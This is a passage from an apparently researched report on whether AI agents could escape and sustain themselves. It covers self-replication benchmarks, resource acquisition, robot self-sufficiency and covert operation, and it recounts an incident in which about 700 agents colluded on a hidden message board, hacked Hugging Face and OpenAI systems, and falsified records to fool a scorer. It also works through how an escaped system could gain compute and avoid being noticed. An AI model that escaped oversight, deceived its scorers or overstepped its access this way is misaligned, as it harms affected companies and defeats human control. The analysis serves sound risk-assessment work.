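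If failure rates differ between tasks, the average chance of success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer, because the agent often still succeeds at long tasks with low failure rates. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a few very high ones. The average chance of success is then 1/(1 + *t*/*H*), which is METR's curve with *b* equal to 1. For a 480-hour job and a 40-hour horizon, this gives 1 in 13, or about 8%, which is about 300 times the earlier answer. Both formulas give 50% at 40 hours, and there are hardly any measurements at 480 hours to show which is more accurate there.

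Neither estimate, one in a billion or one in 4,096, is therefore good evidence that a long plan would fail. Even with a constant failure rate, if the 40-hour figure were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the estimated chance of success could be anywhere from about 1 in 200 million to 1 in 37. An AI system with aims of its own could also choose a plan made up of work it does well. It could run thousands of copies in the hope that one succeeds, though this works only if the failures are independent and don't alert anybody. More attempts would not help with tasks like those GPT-5 failed every time.

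The formulas also treat the three months as a single task that one mistake can ruin. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anybody could split them up. Keeping a computer running for three months is more like working through those problems than writing a 480-hour program. A building's caretaker makes many mistakes in a year, but they rarely destroy the building. Success in this kind of work depends on how often a single mistake is fatal, which a test of long software projects can't measure.

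### Long runs so far

The clearest evidence on long software projects comes from MirrorCode, which tests whether AI agents can rebuild 25 programs, including interpreters, cryptographic tools and bioinformatics software. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program, gotree, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one obscure command for editing dates.

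The Decoder reported that when Epoch AI released the full benchmark in July 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed the most complex tasks. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. The benchmark's programs are public, so the models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they had memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have helped but didn't dominate the results.

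An agent worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600, or less than $6 an hour. Because it worked day and night, that is about 456 hours, close to the 480 of the three-month job. So an agent can already keep working for weeks, but MirrorCode agents have no internet access, accounts or money, and their target never changes. For the updated leaderboard, Epoch AI limits each attempt to seven days.

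METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar limit on what agents could do between March and June. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. METR also found that agents had cheated in some long tasks they appeared to have completed. A faked result may fool an employer until somebody checks it, but an agent working only for itself gains nothing by faking a backup, since it will need the files.

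Simulated businesses test whether an agent stays coherent while its situation changes. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then kept getting worse and rarely recovered. One agent decided that its business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Those models are long out of date. Andon Labs' second version, released in November 2025, covers a simulated year, and leading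 models ended it with several times their starting money. However, a simulated year takes much less than a year to run, and it includes only the problems its designers thought of.

Since April 2025, the AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, has given a group of agents their own computers, a shared chat and access to the real internet, with goals such as raising money for charity. The first group raised about $2,000 in a month. The project has lasted far longer than any benchmark run, but people choose the goals, replace the models and maintain the computers, and in the early months visitors could give the agents advice. The project is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform without this human involvement, though it is good evidence of how they handle awkward websites and each other.

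### Work that no program can mark

Most jobs have no set of tests to pass. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of human colleagues. The agents had to find background information and choose their tools themselves. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

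*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November with six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research work, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness matters most for unattended work, because an agent with no manager to send back a poor draft has to recognise the problem itself.

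Results on METR's new open-ended tasks are similar. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

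The most pessimistic figures for agents come from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data to estimate the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. If the failure rate is constant, 16 minutes at 80% corresponds to about 50 minutes at 50%, which puts an even chance at the three-month job more than nine doublings away instead of 3.6. Those doublings would take 33 months at METR's pace, but Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October.

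Naam's critics have objected that some of the jobs may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead. Staff also give agents vague requests that a colleague would ask about before starting. The figures therefore understate the agents' skill, but they are a fairly good guide to unattended work, where vague situations are common and there is nobody to ask. An escaped system would at least know what it was trying to do, whereas an agent working from a one-line request may not.

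### The demand for persistent agents

Customers pay for agents that keep working. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. The demand extends to long jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long, though he sees little advantage in it over Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

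Customers do pay for some long unsupervised work. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) describes building an agent that works while he sleeps, and praises Claude Fable 5 because he rarely had to fix its output. But such an agent runs unattended for only eight hours before a person reads the results and can correct them. A Dot also depends on its user, because it works through accounts the user has connected and the bank sends security codes to the user's phone.

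Most of the commercial value of leaving an agent unsupervised for longer comes from extending the time between checks from hours to weeks, and customers have little reason to pay for more than that. Suppose an agent works 160 hours a month and each check takes ten minutes. Hourly checks would take up nearly 27 hours of somebody's month, daily checks a little over three hours, weekly checks 40 minutes, and a single monthly check ten minutes. An agent that never needed checking would save only ten minutes a month compared with one checked monthly.

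But for a firm with 10,000 agents, supervising each one for ten minutes a month takes about ten full-time employees, and that is worth saving. As companies run more agents, they may come to want them to work unsupervised for longer than any individual customer would ask for. Such a firm would probably still keep a few people to handle what the agents couldn't, since this costs very little per agent and someone has to be responsible for the results.

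Customers also check for reasons other than the agent's mistakes. They change their minds, and they are legally responsible for what they buy and sign. When a situation is unclear, most would like the agent to stop and ask. An agent that loses its password and waits until Monday for help delays the work by a weekend, but one that opens a new account in the owner's name without asking may do much more harm.

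Hardly any customers would pay for the remaining part of this ability, which is coping when no person will ever step in. An escaped system would have to earn money to stay running and solve every problem that an owner now solves, from a request for a security code to the closure of the company that rents it computers. These problems might be rare, but suppose one arises each month and failing to solve it is fatal. An agent that could solve nine in ten of them would have a 53% chance of lasting six months, and one that could solve half would have a chance of under 2%.

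Commercial experience is little evidence of which of those figures is more accurate, because an owner usually steps in before the agent has to manage alone. An escaped system might also get around the problem by finding a helper with a phone and a bank account, who need not know what they were working for.

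## Obtaining money, computing power and physical upkeep without human help

Even with the use of a helper's bank account, an escaped AI system would need computers to run on and a steady supply of money to pay for them. Autonomous resource acquisition is the ability to obtain such things when nobody has provided them and no owner is acting on the system's behalf. The system can still trade with people, for example by renting a server, and so rely on the staff who keep the data centre running. A self-sufficient AI would have to manage without those people too, which is far harder.

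To run a second copy of itself on a rented machine, an agent has to get money, open an account with a cloud company and pass any identity check the company requires. Then it has to copy the model's weights onto the machine, start the software that runs them, pay the monthly bill and repair whatever breaks. If it takes over somebody else's computer instead, it can avoid the rent and the identity check, but the owner will want the computer back.

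The table below applies the test of commercial demand to each part separately.

| Part | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money lawfully | paid for in a different form | Customers want agents that earn money for them |
| Obtaining money by fraud or theft | trained against | Criminals want it, but developers and ordinary customers do not |
| Renting computing power | paid for in a different form | Customers want agents that rent servers for them |
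| Taking over other people's computers | trained against | Security testers buy some of the skill |
| Passing identity checks under a false name | trained against | Customers want help with their own forms, under their own names |
| Getting its weights out of a company | not paid for | An agent needs this only if its weights are not free to download |
| Copying and running a model | paid for in a different form | Firms often install AI models on new servers |
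| Maintaining the copies | paid for in a different form | Firms want their services to stay up, but nobody is trying to remove them |
| Maintaining power, chips and machines with no people | paid for in a different form | Factory owners want fewer workers, but seldom need to have none |

Customers pay for agents that can do most of these steps on an owner's behalf. Demand is lowest for three steps that someone is trying to prevent: getting model weights out of a company that guards them, passing an identity check with forged documents, and keeping control of a machine whose owner wants the intruder removed.

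### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a test of the abilities an AI system would need to spread across the internet. Researchers worked backwards from that outcome to abilities they could test. They arrived at 20 families of tasks in four groups: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

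In one family of tasks, the agent has to sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to install a working copy of itself on other machines, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI ran the tasks in sealed-off test systems and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment companies.

The test covered seven leading models of the time. They did well when a website or program provided clear steps, such as for renting a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting installations from scratch or to get past realistic protection of the weights.

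The best model had a better than 50% chance of success on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. However, AISI gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted it as passed if any one of them worked. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance each time to reach 50%. Failed attempts matter little when the task is to fill in a form, but an agent that tries to get past a company's security may have only one attempt, since a failure could alert the staff.

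AISI designed the benchmark mainly to show what models cannot do. A model that fails at a necessary part probably can't replicate, unless it can get around that part, for example by having a human accomplice pass the identity check. Passing every part separately doesn't show that a model can combine them. Some failures may also reflect a model's inclination rather than its ability, because models sometimes refused a task, skipped the ethically dubious parts or claimed to have finished without doing anything.

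A widely repeated figure, that success on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The detailed result in that report covers only 11 of the 20 task families. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI used simplified versions of the tasks and thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

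An average success rate of 60% is also a poor guide to whether an agent can complete the whole process, because that depends heavily on whether it can try again after a failure. If replication takes four steps and the agent has a 60% chance at each attempt, it would complete all four 13% of the time with one attempt per step, but 77% of the time with up to three.

### Experiments in 2026

The newest published RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, so later evidence comes from other experiments, several of which test the whole process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models copied themselves to vulnerable machines without human help, and that the copies did the same. *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (Goldman, 2026) describes a self-spreading program, built by University of Toronto researchers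 and driven by a language model, that broke into nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested the narrower skill of writing the code for replication. Five of nine flagship models wrote code that made a working copy of itself, which then made another. Two of seven medium-sized models with freely available weights also succeeded. None of the 18 models that the researchers compressed and ran on their own computers did, though the compression may have weakened them.

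Small models matter because anyone can download them and no company can switch off all the copies. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's research into whether such models could spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in a simplified test. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

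In remarks that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. An experiment on ability can reasonably instruct a model to spread, because whether it would do so unasked is a separate question. The missing password is a more serious problem, because a program has to get into a machine to spread to it. The models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* did have to break in, although the machines had known kinds of weakness.

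By late 2026, the best models could copy themselves onto poorly defended computers. The experiments that showed this are much weaker evidence about whether the copies could earn enough money to cover their own costs, or survive for months while people tried to remove them.

### Earning money compared with taking computers

Businesses increasingly let agents handle money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI models use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new connectors let agents act, for example by trading or transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked, so the trend is better evidence of demand for agents that handle money than of how well agents can do it.

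Running a profitable shop takes the same skill whoever keeps the profit, so the fact that leading models now make money in simulated businesses is some evidence about how well escaped agents could earn money. But an escaped agent would have to cover its own costs, which can be considerable. For example, the agent that worked on a MirrorCode program for 19 days cost $2,600, a rate of about $50,000 a year.

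An escaped copy of a commercial model would also have to find customers, competing with the developer's authorised copies, which do the same work and come with a contract. It could charge less, because developers' prices cover more than computing, but the profit would probably be modest. If it earned 10% more than its costs each month and spent the surplus on running more copies, the number of copies would double about every seven months and take six years to reach a thousand.

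Taking computers could be much faster. Zhou and Freeman expect that a program spreading through insecure devices would double in a matter of days. At three days per doubling, it would reach a thousand devices in a month. But these devices would be slow and run small models, so a thousand TV boxes would be far less useful to an AI system than a thousand servers in a data centre. Every device also has an owner, and security companies are paid to remove unwanted programs.

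An agent that pays its bills gives people much less reason to look for it than one that steals computing power. Developers are improving the skills an agent needs to earn money lawfully, because customers want them, while trying to restrict many of the skills it needs to steal. Stealing is faster, so an escaped system could run on stolen computing power until it had earned enough to rent its own.

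### What an owner still provides

Suppose a developer sells an agent that can run an online shoe shop, manage the shop's servers and pay its suppliers. The shop's owner provides a legal identity, a bank account and permission to use them. If the owner vanished, the agent would be just as good at selling shoes, but it would eventually lose its accounts.

Much of what an AI agent lacks to support itself without human help is opportunity rather than skill, just as a skilled accountant without identity papers can't open a bank account. Identity checks protect people from escaped AI systems, but this protection depends on how careful banks and cloud companies are, and it can disappear even if AI doesn't improve.

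Models may get better at forging documents even though developers discourage it. AISI expected later models to do much better on its identity check because image generators had improved since the test, and customers pay for realistic images for many reasons besides forgery. An agent might also avoid the check by using cryptocurrency, which models already handled well in 2025.

The shop agent also lacks a copy of its own weights. If it runs on a closed model, it sends requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut it off. Running a shop gives it little practice at copying the weights from those servers. An agent that runs on a model whose weights are free to download can get them easily, but the model is less capable. According to outside data in AISI's trends report, free models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. If the lag stays about that long, keeping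 the best models' weights secure would delay this kind of escape by months for any given level of ability. It would still keep the most capable models from escaping, which are the ones people would find hardest to remove.

### AI systems that need no people

An agent that paid all its own bills would still depend on the people who generate electricity, replace broken parts and make chips. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the end of that dependence as a milestone for forecasters. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could survive and keep growing after every human had died. It would have to repair its machines and power stations to survive. Continued growth would eventually also require it to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make chips.

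Cotra is interested in this milestone partly out of fear that AI systems might drive humanity extinct. A system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its electricity. A takeover doesn't require killing everyone, so a system that isn't self-sufficient might still take over. But if it planned ahead and aimed to survive, it would have to keep some people alive.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

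Lee bases his view on how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company behind them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because they need human upkeep and the profit margins are thin. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, and he doesn't think that prototype is close. Robots' hands are much less sensitive than people's, and nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor.

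Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and the main problem is probably their AI rather than their hardware. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful fairly quickly. She also asks whether it would be reasonable to expect production to double every year once everybody agrees that the robots are good enough. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it is under way, but doubts that the robots would be cheap enough to repair.

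Suppose factories make 10,000 adequate robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about 20 million after ten years, 100 million after 12 or 13, and a billion after 16. Whether self-sufficiency takes 20 million robots or a billion therefore changes the date by only about six years, so most of the difference between the two forecasts has to come from when the doubling starts and whether it continues. The date also depends on how long the robots last. If each lasted only a month, fewer than a million of the 20 million would still be working.

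Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra expects AI systems to acquire this knowledge through training on the work itself, or to learn so quickly that they can work it out by trial and error. She also thinks that AI systems far more intelligent than people might do without robots by designing tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee thinks that might take decades of research.

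### Who would pay to automate the last jobs

Training AI systems on the work of a chip factory costs money, so Cotra's forecast depends partly on who would gain from it. In the debate, interviewer Clara Collier suggested that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would profit hugely from running its factories without people. Lee was unsure, because although TSMC would save thousands of salaries, the factories might not run much faster, and he supposed that machines already did most of the routine work.

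Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and that the main gain would come from building more factories without finding and training staff. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the bottleneck is expertise that is hard to write down, which robots alone would not supply.

Collier then pointed out that a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, many of which have less reason to automate. At a small quarry, for example, somebody might clear a blocked conveyor belt twice a week. No robotics company would build a special machine for that job, and no AI developer would buy a simulated quarry to train a model in.

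Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would do most of these jobs. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods made for each. Developers later automated coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions at about the same time, by training models on a very broad range of material. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern. A robot with broad enough training might clear a conveyor belt it had never seen, even if nobody had paid to train it for quarry work.

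This is a good answer to who would pay for the training, but the quarry's owner would still have to buy the robot. Lee expects most firms to find it cheaper to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Replacing that person would save the quarry very little. A general-purpose robot would have to cost less per hour than someone who can also drive the truck and answer the phone.

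Lee's argument is weaker for industries that grow quickly. If machines take over 99% of a job that used to need 100 people, one person is enough. If the industry then grows a hundredfold, it needs 100 people again. If companies can't hire them, the last 1% of the job limits the whole industry and becomes well worth automating. This could easily happen in chip factories. It is less likely in quarries, although making a hundred times as many chips would also require more quartz.

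While people own the quarries, commercial demand determines which jobs machines take over. But AI systems that had already taken over could send robots to clear the conveyor belt even at a loss. Weak commercial demand might therefore delay self-sufficiency while people remain in control, but do little to delay it afterwards.

### Keeping a human workforce

AI systems could keep themselves running much sooner with some human workers. Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical jobs while AI systems tell them what to do. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

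Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take. Cotra had in mind millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know the number but it would be far more than thousands, because the jobs are so spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

The number of workers that AI systems needed would affect how much power people kept after a takeover. Tens of millions of workers could shut the systems down if they all stopped work. But dictators also depend on other people to run their power stations, and they often stay in power for decades because those people find it hard to act together. If AI systems instructed workers through earpieces, each worker would also be easier to replace, since the expertise would belong to the AI system. If a few thousand people were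 enough, a system would have far fewer to pay, deceive or threaten. Cotra points out that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could then make a takeover possible.

Over the next few years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable they are. Lee is especially interested in their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robots improve a lot but few of them are humanoid, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work as evidence. She would also like somebody to map the whole production of AI, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

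## Acting covertly and against opponents

People can shut down AI systems as long as the systems depend on them for electricity, repairs and chips. A system attempting a takeover would have to hide its plan until people could no longer shut it down, or outmanoeuvre those trying to stop it. Customers want agents that work openly and stop on request, so the abilities to hide a plan and outmanoeuvre opponents are among the most likely to lag behind.

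*Covert operation* is carrying out a plan so that the people who would object don't notice it, or at least don't understand what they notice. *Strategic judgement* is choosing well between aims and risks when no quick result will show which choice was right. It includes knowing when to wait and when to give up. *Modelling an opponent* is working out what someone who wants to stop you knows and how they will respond to your next move.

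Ordinary lying and cheating require much less ability than acting covertly for a long time. An agent that claims to have run a test it never ran needs only one false sentence, which works until somebody checks. An employee who secretly runs a second business from the office for a year has a harder task than one who pads an expense claim, because he has to keep everything he does consistent with his story and guess which colleagues are becoming suspicious. Cheating is already common. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* mentions a cybersecurity study in which AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. That is weak evidence about whether any of those models could keep a secret for a year.

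### The arithmetic of staying unnoticed

An agent that makes one noticeable error in every 1,000 actions is excellent at most paid work. If it processes invoices, for example, a clerk spots the occasional error, the agent corrects it, and the customer renews the subscription. But if the same agent were secretly copying its developer's files, one noticed error might end the plan.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody notices an error in any one action. If the actions are independent, the chance that nobody notices an error in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance for 1,000 actions is about 37%.

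| Chance of a noticed error per action | Unnoticed through 100 actions | Through 1,000 | Through 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Moving from the first row to the second saves a customer with 1,000 invoices about one correction, but it raises a hidden system's chance of survival from 37% to 90%. Larger groups of agents need far lower error rates. If 700 agents take 1,000 actions each, the chance that nobody notices any error is under 0.1%, even at one noticed error in 100,000 actions.

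Reliability alone doesn't lower *p* enough, because an action can be flawless and still conspicuous. An agent that correctly copies an enormous file at three in the morning may set off an alarm. To avoid this, it has to know what ordinary activity looks like to the people watching. Repairing errors greatly improves an agent's chances on a long software project, but it helps less here because somebody may see an error before the agent repairs it.

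But people who notice something don't always act on it. If they investigate only one in ten of the errors they notice, an agent with a *p* of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 actions without an investigation. A long run without interruption is therefore weak evidence of stealth unless we know what people saw and what they did about it.

### What agents could do in early 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. According to its progress report, METR ran four of its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. These tests are part of the evidence that, as mentioned earlier, agents are strong at software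 work but weak at strategic judgement and stealth. Agents were also much weaker when a task required a good understanding of an adversary.

METR then considered whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

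METR rates misbehaviour on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly goes beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is how much it does to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or acted deceptively to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken drastic action to gain long-term power.

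Agents would have struggled to hide partly because they had to reason in ordinary language to do anything difficult, and the company can read that reasoning. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model got past its monitoring with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas an agent has to plan where the company can see it. METR believes that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the notes and brainstorming too.

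The companies had some influence over what METR published. Each could have left the pilot silently and could redact private information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become much harder to remove.

### The Hugging Face incident

Four months later, an accident tested some of these abilities on a much larger scale. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

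*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

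The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents might find it. The agent had concluded that the flaw in its program could never yield the flag. Within an hour, another agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that a third agent had confirmed the method within four hours.

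Some of the agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. The agents then spent days looking for a general way to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the extra work did not improve their scores.

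The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project, as agents looked there for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents extracted data from the company's servers and then gained the ability to run commands on them. Hundreds of other agents stopped their own work to join in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

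Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then gained access to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research computer cluster that supported the agents' test environments. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

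Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified small parts of those records to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

### The conditions

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

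About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's description, quoted by CyberScoop, says the model was trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. OpenAI later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym if they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is a difference in what the models tend to do, and it is not evidence that they would be less skilled if they did attack.

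So the incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave like this, but much better evidence of what such agents can do when they try. It is also rare evidence about large groups of agents, since few researchers would deliberately release 700 of them on a real company.

### What the agents showed they could do

The agents organised themselves without a manager. The agent that founded the message board had little of its computing budget left, so on 9 July it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. Agents divided the work, held back when a coordinator asked them to, and vetoed each other's plans.

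Customers pay for agents that cooperate on a shared job, but these agents had separate jobs and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. They also continued projects after the agents that started them were gone, which matters for a takeover because a plan might take longer than any one agent runs. Cotra notes that agents using a different model found the old messages on 19 July and, according to OpenAI's report, completed a step that the earlier group had failed to complete.

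Some of the small-scale planning was sensible. When an experiment was likely to ruin the volunteer's own task, coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent dropped a risky experiment just before submitting its answer because it estimated that the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the result would help was less than 5%.

The coordination also failed in ordinary ways. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. When the agents' computers restarted unexpectedly, agents announced patterns based on very little data and made predictions that turned out wrong. Wijk and colleagues warn that they may be overestimating how well the agents worked together. They had more than a thousand very long records, too many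 to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and often found its work unreliable.

None of the agents told a person what was going on, though the investigators' search found between three and six that considered it. A human conspiracy of this size would be very unlikely to stay secret. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 170,000. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggests that the agents behaved alike because nearly all of them were copies of the same model in the same situation. Behaving alike helps a group stay covert, but here it came from a shared inclination rather than from skill at keeping secrets. A few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but their refusals did not alert anyone outside the group.

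Similarity also has a drawback, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The agents believed for days, largely without challenge, that a scorer was checking their methods. A more varied group might have included one that submitted the flag anyway.

### What they did not show

The agents showed poor strategic judgement in the decisions that mattered most. They had a working cheat within four hours, then committed serious crimes against another company to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. It was reasonable to read the paper and take it seriously. The larger failure was to keep escalating without good evidence that this would help. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would serve their purpose. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned the scorer when giving their reasons,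 and 44 were partly just exploring.

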